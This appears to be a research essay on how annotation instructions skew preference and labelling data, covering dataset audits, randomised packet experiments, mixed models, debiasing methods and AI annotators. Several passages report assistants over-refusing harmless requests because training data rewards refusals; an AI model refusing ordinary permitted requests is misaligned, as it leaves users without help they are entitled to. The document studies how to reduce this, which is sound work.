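*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which is easier to read and can also reveal annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues compared the two methods and found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences with their own, including the one against refusals in LMArena.

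Other audits choose their categories in advance. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven groups of human values from work in philosophy and ethics. Five researchers labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset by hand, and a classifier trained on their labels sorted the rest. In the hand-labelled sample, 37% of items were about finding practical information and 31% about gaining knowledge. Only 3% fell under justice and rights, the group that includes privacy. The researchers conclude that the data under-represents social and civic values.

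Their figures reflect the subjects of the conversations more than what annotators preferred. The classifier put 33.8% of winning replies and 33.7% of losing ones under knowledge, and 1.76% of both under justice and rights. One conversation in the justice group consists of a user asking how to buy a slave and the assistant replying "Are you sure you want to do that?" The match may also have a technical cause. The classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and the two versions of a conversation in this dataset are identical until the last reply, so it may have read the same text for both versions of longer conversations.

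An audit like this can still show which subjects writers rarely covered under a given set of instructions. The researchers also found harmful replies among the preferred ones, as Chehbouni and colleagues did.

Differences in subject matter can also look like differences in preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore checks what each dataset contains before studying whether preference data rewards agreeing with the user. Anthropic's dataset consists mostly of factual exchanges, while Community Alignment has more about morality and relationships. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) has more users who make false claims and more who seem unwilling to be corrected. If annotators reward agreement more often in one dataset, it may be because its users were right more often.

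### Assigning packets at random

None of these tests can show that an instruction caused a pattern, because two datasets collected with different packets usually also differ in their workers, prompts and models. Even the same instruction can produce different data. People in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about their values, but Movva and colleagues found that the models' replies in PRISM differed mainly in style and willingness to engage, while those in Community Alignment differed in the values they expressed. This is probably because PRISM's replies came from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment's came from one model told to give answers with "diverse values".

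Asking annotators the same question twice also doesn't show whether the instructions skewed their answers, because each annotator can be swayed and still answer consistently.

Randomly assigning packets to workers avoids these problems because the groups then have, on average, the same tastes, diligence and experience. If everything else about the task is also the same, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the packets.

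Suppose a company wants to know why its annotators favour refusals. It shows them borderline requests, each with a refusal and a cautious answer. It writes four instruction packets, each of which asks one of two questions and either includes or omits a sample refusal marked "great response". It collects 500 comparisons with each packet. The table shows how often annotators chose the refusal.

| Question | With the sample | Without it |
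|---|---|---|
| Which reply is less harmful? | 62% | 55% |
| Which reply is better? | 48% | 35% |

The average is 50%, and the standard deviation of the four figures is

√((12² + 5² + 2² + 15²) / 3) ≈ 11.5 points

If the packets made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the figures would typically vary by only

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 points

Removing that chance variation leaves a spread of √(11.5² − 2.2²) ≈ 11.3 points due to the packets. Because the company tested every combination of the two features, it can also separate their effects. Asking about harm raised the average refusal rate by 17 points, and adding the sample raised it by 10.

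Feffer and colleagues didn't cross examples and definitions in this way in their red-teaming simulations. They estimated that the remaining differences between their five source instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.16. But they had already attributed some of the differences between sources to examples and definitions, so this figure probably understates how much the choice of source mattered.

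The sampling error of 2.2 points is also too low if a few people made all the comparisons. If workers' own refusal rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the sampling error rises to about 5.2 points with ten workers per packet and about 7 with five. A spread of 11.5 points is then much harder to distinguish from chance differences in who got which packet. In the hate speech experiment, Kern and colleagues had about 180 annotators per layout, who each labelled at most 50 tweets, and their statistical tests accounted for each person having labelled many tweets.

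A mixed model makes that allowance by estimating several sources of variation together:

log-odds of choosing the refusal = μ + packet + worker + item

Here μ is the overall level, and each packet has its own effect. The model treats the worker effects and the item effects as random draws from two separate bell curves centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve.

If one worker chooses refusals more often than others who judged the same pairs with the same packet, the model attributes the difference to the worker. If nearly everyone chooses the refusal for one pair, whichever packet they have, the model attributes that to the pair. The remaining difference between packets is the packet effect. To separate these three effects, the company needs to show the same pairs under every packet, have several people judge each pair, and have each person judge many pairs. It should also keep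 each worker on one packet, because someone who has seen the sample refusal may remember it after switching.

Workers may also differ in how they respond to the same feature. Movva and colleagues used a mixed model to estimate how much preferences for reply formatting vary between people. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A packet might similarly influence some workers but not others, though measuring this directly would require people to work with more than one packet.

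The mixed model can't replace random assignment. If one supplier's workers all used the old packet and another's all used the new one, no formula could separate the packet's effect from the supplier's.

The same design works for writing tasks. A company could randomly give half its writers the example about a girlfriend's texts and the other half one about stolen medical records, then compare how many of their prompts concern partners. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two packets, it needs about 1,600 independent items from each. If the company was going to collect that much data anyway, the only extra work is writing a second packet and recording which packet was used for each item.

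An experiment like this can't show which packet is right, because that depends on whether annotators are meant to extend the company's judgement or give their own.

A difference in the labels doesn't guarantee a difference in the trained model. To check, the company has to train a separate model on each packet's data, as Kern and colleagues did for each layout. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting points and averaged the results, so that chance variation in one run wouldn't look like an effect of the layout.

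## How to correct skew

Skew is cheapest to correct early, before writers have produced much data. *Designing Data* (2023) describes how developers can write down the distribution they expect, then check the data against it as it arrives. For example, a company might decide that partners and ex-partners should feature in about a fifth of its privacy prompts. If they appear in 80 of the first 200, the company can change its instructions to writers before paying for another 10,000 prompts.

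### Changing the examples

Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each writer a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples, instead of showing everyone the same ones. An earlier experiment indicates that varying the examples matters more than rotating them.

In *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers reworded banking questions such as "when does the bank close?" over three rounds. After a shared first round, one version of the task kept the same starting sentences, another drew new ones at random from the workers' answers, and a third used the answers least like the rest. The researchers found these by converting each sentence to an embedding and measuring its distance from the average. Mistakes also tend to be far from the average, so other workers checked these sentences before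 anyone reused them.

On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, the dataset produced with fixed sentences scored 0.911, the one with random rotation 0.916 and the one with unusual sentences 0.944. Random rotation added little because a random draw from a repetitive pool is usually another repetitive sentence. A simple classifier trained on either of the first two datasets correctly sorted 81% of the questions in the third, compared with 98% for one trained on the third dataset itself. The classifier trained on the third dataset also did about as well on the other two datasets' test questions as the classifiers trained on those datasets.

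These workers were supposed to reword the sentences they saw, so those sentences probably influenced their writing more than examples in a safety packet would. The company would also want its examples to vary in victim and method, since there are many ways to ask about an ex's phone.

A team can also vary the rest of the instruction packet, as Google DeepMind did when it used a program to assign red-teamers different rules and uses for the model. Using several layouts or wordings keeps one layout's quirks from affecting every item, but it won't remove a fault they all share.

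### Banning overused words

Another remedy is to tell writers which words to avoid. In *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection*, Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a simple classifier on the questions collected so far and found the words it relied on most to recognise each kind of request. They banned those words in the next round and repeated the process. Workers who couldn't use "capital" when rewording "What is the capital of Florida?" wrote things like "where is the seat of government in florida".

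The researchers compared this with the two earlier approaches, fixed starting sentences and unusual ones. They also tried a mixture of all three with the same total amount of data. The table shows how accurately the language model BERT recognised banking requests.

| Training data | Tested on fixed-sentence data | Tested on unusual-sentence data | Tested on banned-word data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentences | 99% | 83% | 84% |
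| Unusual sentences | 99% | 98% | 81% |
| Banned words | 99% | 90% | 98% |
| Mixture | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Each remedy solved a problem that the other did not, so a company has reason to use both. All four models look equally good if judged only by the fixed-sentence test.

Banning words can make writing strange. One worker who couldn't use "tires" or "change" asked "when do i need new shoes on my car?" Larson and colleagues found that sentences sometimes became odder as more words were banned, and suggest that banning two words may be enough.

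For safety data, where a ban applies matters as much as how many words it covers. If the company bans "without him knowing" only from harmful prompts, the phrase will remain in harmless ones and become a sign that a request is safe. If it bans the phrase everywhere, writers may switch to "secretly" or "behind his back", and the model can learn those instead.

### Redesigning the writing task

Researchers have also tried to prevent annotation artifacts by changing the task. Four experiments tested such changes with careful comparisons, and the results were mostly disappointing for improving training data.

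In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared the MultiNLI task, where people write true, possibly true and false sentences about a premise, with four alternatives. They collected 8,500 items with each of the five tasks. To measure each dataset's usefulness, they trained the language model RoBERTa on it and then on eight other language tasks, and averaged the scores.

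| What annotators did | Label guessed from the hypothesis alone | Average score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote sentences about a premise | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Wrote sentences about a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edited a sentence similar to the premise | 45.1% | 70.3 |

Editing removed most of the clues, including the link between negation and contradiction, but the original task produced the most useful training data. In the fourth alternative, annotators wrote sentences that were true or false of one premise but not of a similar one. This gave an average score of 69.2, compared with 67.3 for RoBERTa without any of the collected data.

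The original task also came first with a second model, but by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. Many annotators worked on several versions in turn and had received more feedback by the later ones, which should have favoured the alternatives. The researchers suspect that an open-ended request encourages useful creativity, and they call the artifacts a tolerable side effect. That may be right for teaching general language skills, but it is more worrying when the artifact is a phrase that makes an assistant refuse.

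Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, had people label sentence pairs instead of writing them. Software paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or paired an English sentence with a translation of its foreign counterpart. Labelling cost less than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many items. Training RoBERTa on these pairs before training it on five other tasks lowered its average score on those tasks by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while starting with the human-written sets changed the average by half a point or less. With BERT, the two kinds of data did about equally well.

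Words such as "never" predicted the label much less well in the automatic pairs, but word overlap between premise and hypothesis predicted it better. In the pairs that software had matched from news stories, the two sentences shared 47% of their distinct words on average when the label was "true", and about 22% otherwise. In the human-written news set, the figures were 24% and 18%. The software had looked for similar sentences, and the most similar ones tended to mean the same thing, so a model could get many labels right by counting shared words.

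In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021), linguists looked for bad habits while crowdworkers were still writing. Three groups of workers wrote over five weekly rounds, and one group had no help. For the second group, the linguists banned five to seven more words each round and paid small bonuses for optional challenges. One challenge was to use a word banned under a different label, which helps stop banned words from becoming clues to the labels that still allow them. The third group could also discuss the task with the linguists in a chat channel.

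As the data accumulated, a model that saw only the hypothesis got better at guessing the label in every group, but it improved less in the two groups with linguists. Those groups' items were also harder for a model trained on MultiNLI, which labelled 82% and 84% of them correctly, compared with 87% of the unaided group's. But training on data from the groups with linguists did not improve results on two outside tests, and the chat channel made no measurable difference. Including the linguists' time, items cost 31% more without the chat and 58% more with it. Workers attempted the challenges on only 21% to 29% of items, and more than half said they would have done more for better pay.

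Training the writers had a larger effect. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. The table shows how much better people did than RoBERTa on questions where all the checkers agreed and how often a model chose the right answer without seeing the question.

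| Method | People's lead over RoBERTa (points) | Right without the question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 7.0 | 70% | $1.75 |
| Writers also explained each question | 5.5 | 58% | $2.00 |
| Tutorial, then feedback mostly from other workers | 9.7 | 58% | $5.00 |
| Tutorial, then feedback from experts | 13.9 | 52% | $3.76 |

The explanations did little to make the questions harder. About half of a sample of 100 questions were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of those were trivial. Feedback from other workers was less effective than feedback from experts, probably because the workers agreed with each other much less than the experts did about which questions were good (an alpha of 0.33, compared with 0.65).

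The expert method's improvement may come partly from selecting better writers rather than from teaching them, since only a fifth of the people who completed the tutorial reached the final round. The expert group also wrote more generic questions, such as "Which of the following is true?" These made up 15% of its questions, compared with 3% in the group with instructions only. Models trained on the expert group's questions did no better on the other groups' questions, although the datasets of about 1,500 items may have been too small to show a benefit.

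These experiments support spending extra money on test data, where a clue that gives away the answer makes the score misleading. They give weaker support for spending it on training data. Parrish and colleagues found no improvement on MultiNLI, an outside test, but that test may be unfair because its writers left the usual clues, which help a model that has learned them. Their other outside test came from a different kind of task and also showed no improvement.

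### Adding pairs, filtering and reweighting

A company can correct skew in existing data by adding the kinds of examples it lacks. One way is to make counterfactual edits, in which someone alters an item just enough to change its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers do this to items from SNLI, the caption dataset. Some edited the premise and left the hypothesis alone, so the same hypothesis appeared under two labels and a model could no longer infer the label from the hypothesis alone.

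| Training data | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on edited items |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original items | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 items, original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original items | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on the mixed dataset gave better results on edited test items than training on 60 times as many ordinary items, but slightly worse results on the original items than training on the same amount of ordinary data. The edited test items came from the same editing task as the training items, so some of the gain could be due to familiarity with the editors' habits.

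Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use the idea for testing. A contrast set consists of test items that experts have altered, usually slightly, so that the right answer changes. For the privacy dataset, a writer could keep the suspicious phrase and change the act:

- "How can I see my roommate's bank statements without him knowing?"
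- "How can I plan my roommate's birthday without him knowing?"

The test that keeps the same two replies but changes the prompt is a contrast set for preference data. The matched harmless prompts that reduced over-refusal in Llama 3 worked similarly.

Editors also work from instructions and can develop habits. If they usually make a harmful prompt harmless by adding "for a school project", that phrase becomes a new clue that a prompt is harmless. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) also objects that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. The researchers used a language model to make larger edits, which improved classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. In some settings, the larger edits worked better than edits made by hand.

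Filtering corrects skew by removing items. AFLite, an algorithm introduced with the WinoGrande dataset, removes those that are too easy to predict. It represents each item as a list of numbers, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and tests each one on the rest. An item's score is the share of classifiers not trained on it that label it correctly. The algorithm removes the highest-scoring items and repeats the process until few easy ones remain.

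An item can be easy to classify because of an artifact or because it is a plain case. A request for instructions to build a pipe bomb is easy to recognise as harmful, and a company wouldn't want to train without any such requests. A filter that removes easy items also tends to keep mislabelled ones, because the classifiers' predictions don't match the wrong labels. If 50 of 1,000 items have the wrong label and the filter removes 600 correctly labelled ones, the share of errors rises from 5% to 12.5%. The filter can also create new clues, as deleting the easy captions from SNLI can.

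Reweighting keeps every item but changes how much each one counts. Suppose "without him knowing" occurs in 360 prompts labelled "refuse" and 40 labelled "answer". If each of the 40 counts nine times, the phrase no longer favours either label. The cost is that the dataset now depends heavily on those 40 prompts. A standard formula for the effective number of items, where w is an item's weight, is

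(Σw)² / Σw² = 720² / 3,600 = 144

so the 400 prompts are worth about as much as 144 equally weighted ones. If no writer produced a harmless prompt with the phrase, there is nothing to give extra weight to, and the company has to collect some.

### Recording which packet produced each item

A company that used several packets can include the packet in the model. In the hypothetical experiment with two questions, each asked with and without a sample refusal, annotators chose the refusal 62%, 55%, 48% and 35% of the time. A simple model of these choices is

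probability of choosing the refusal = σ(s + b)

where s is the refusal's underlying lead over the other reply, and b is the push that a particular packet gives. If the four values of b average zero, s is about zero and the values are roughly 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.6.

But adding 0.6 to every b and subtracting 0.6 from s would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The data show how far apart the packets are but not which one is neutral, so someone has to decide that before the company can use s as a reward.

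Setting the average of b to zero makes sense when the packets are equally good ways of asking the same thing. This is clearly true when they differ only in the order of the two replies or in which of several suitable examples they use. The company should choose each packet's weight deliberately, because otherwise the work schedule determines it. If 80% of the comparisons came from the first packet and the rest were split equally among the others, the merged data would favour the refusal 59% of the time, compared with 50% under equal weights.

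Averaging across packets isn't justified when they contain different questions. "Which reply is less harmful?" and "Which reply is better?" have different correct answers, and averaging those answers doesn't answer either question. The designers have to choose the question they meant to ask. Likewise, they should keep the sample refusal's effect in the reward only if they included the sample to teach company policy.

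### When the annotator is a model

Replacing human annotators with an AI removes fatigue and the temptation to rush, but someone still has to write the AI's prompt, which serves the same purpose as the instructions given to people. Even the narrow true-or-false statements in OpenAI's rule-based rewards are instructions for the model that grades replies.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (September 2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues measured how much AI labels depend on the design of the labelling task. They had seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, label tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using the same 3,000 tweets as the earlier experiment on annotators' screens. They kept the definitions the same and varied whether the model judged the two categories separately or together (and in which order), whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to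 state its confidence. This produced 12 designs, and each model went through each design three times.

| Comparison | Median agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Same model, same design, repeated | 0.91 |
| Same model, different design | 0.76 |
| Model and the human majority | 0.54 |

The share of tweets that AI annotators labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53% across combinations of model and design. With 3,000 tweets, ordinary sampling error for that share is about ±1.7 percentage points. Once the researchers added the variation from repeated runs, designs and models, the margin of error grew to ±17.7 points. A company that checked its AI annotator only by running it twice would miss the variation between designs and models, and would conclude that the labels were dependable.

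No simple correction would fix the skew, because the same change shifted models' labels in different directions. Showing tweets in batches raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Asking for confidence scores also changed the labels, and the scores correlated more closely with a model's agreement with itself than with its agreement with people.

Trying the packet on people first doesn't help much either, because models can respond differently to the same change. Judging both categories together lowered the share that people called offensive by 6 points but raised the share that models did by 2.7 points. The models' hate speech share also varied more, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points across the six designs without confidence scores, compared with 2.7 for people across their five layouts. The two sets of designs weren't the same, though.

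The researchers didn't vary the wording or the examples, so the full effect of a prompt could be larger than they measured. They also didn't train a model on the labels, so it is unknown how much of the effect would carry over to an assistant. They recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs before trusting an AI annotator's figures. This is much easier with a model than with people, because a model can relabel the whole dataset under a second packet without the first one affecting its labels.

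### Publishing the packet

Outsiders can check most of this only if they can see the packet, as Parmar and colleagues could when they measured copying. Designers usually pilot a writing task before the main collection, but Nangia and colleagues point out that papers rarely discuss what the pilots showed.

Dataset creators can use two standard forms of documentation. In a datasheet, they explain why the dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. CrowdWorkSheets adds questions about the annotation work, including who did it, what they earned and how the creators handled disagreement. Both are useful, but a company could truthfully write "workers compared two replies for harmlessness" and leave out that it had asked them to choose the more harmful one.

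A useful release of the instruction packet would include every version of the text and examples, screenshots, details of how writers were paid and their work was checked, and a record of which version produced each item. Other developers could then look for copied phrases, decide whether two datasets answer the same question, or repeat the collection with one thing changed. For AI annotators, Reiter and colleagues also recommend that researchers report the model and its version, the prompt, the batching, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the date.

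Companies can have good reasons to withhold some of this. Detailed rulings on borderline requests could show attackers where a model's limits are, and sample attacks may be dangerous in themselves. Writers who know exactly what reviewers reward can aim for that and little else. Competitors could copy guidelines that took months to write, and provocative examples look bad out of context, as Surge AI found when its document leaked. Most of these reasons apply to the examples and the detailed rulings. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the question on the screen, the order of the replies and the rate of pay, which a company could publish even if it kept the rest private.
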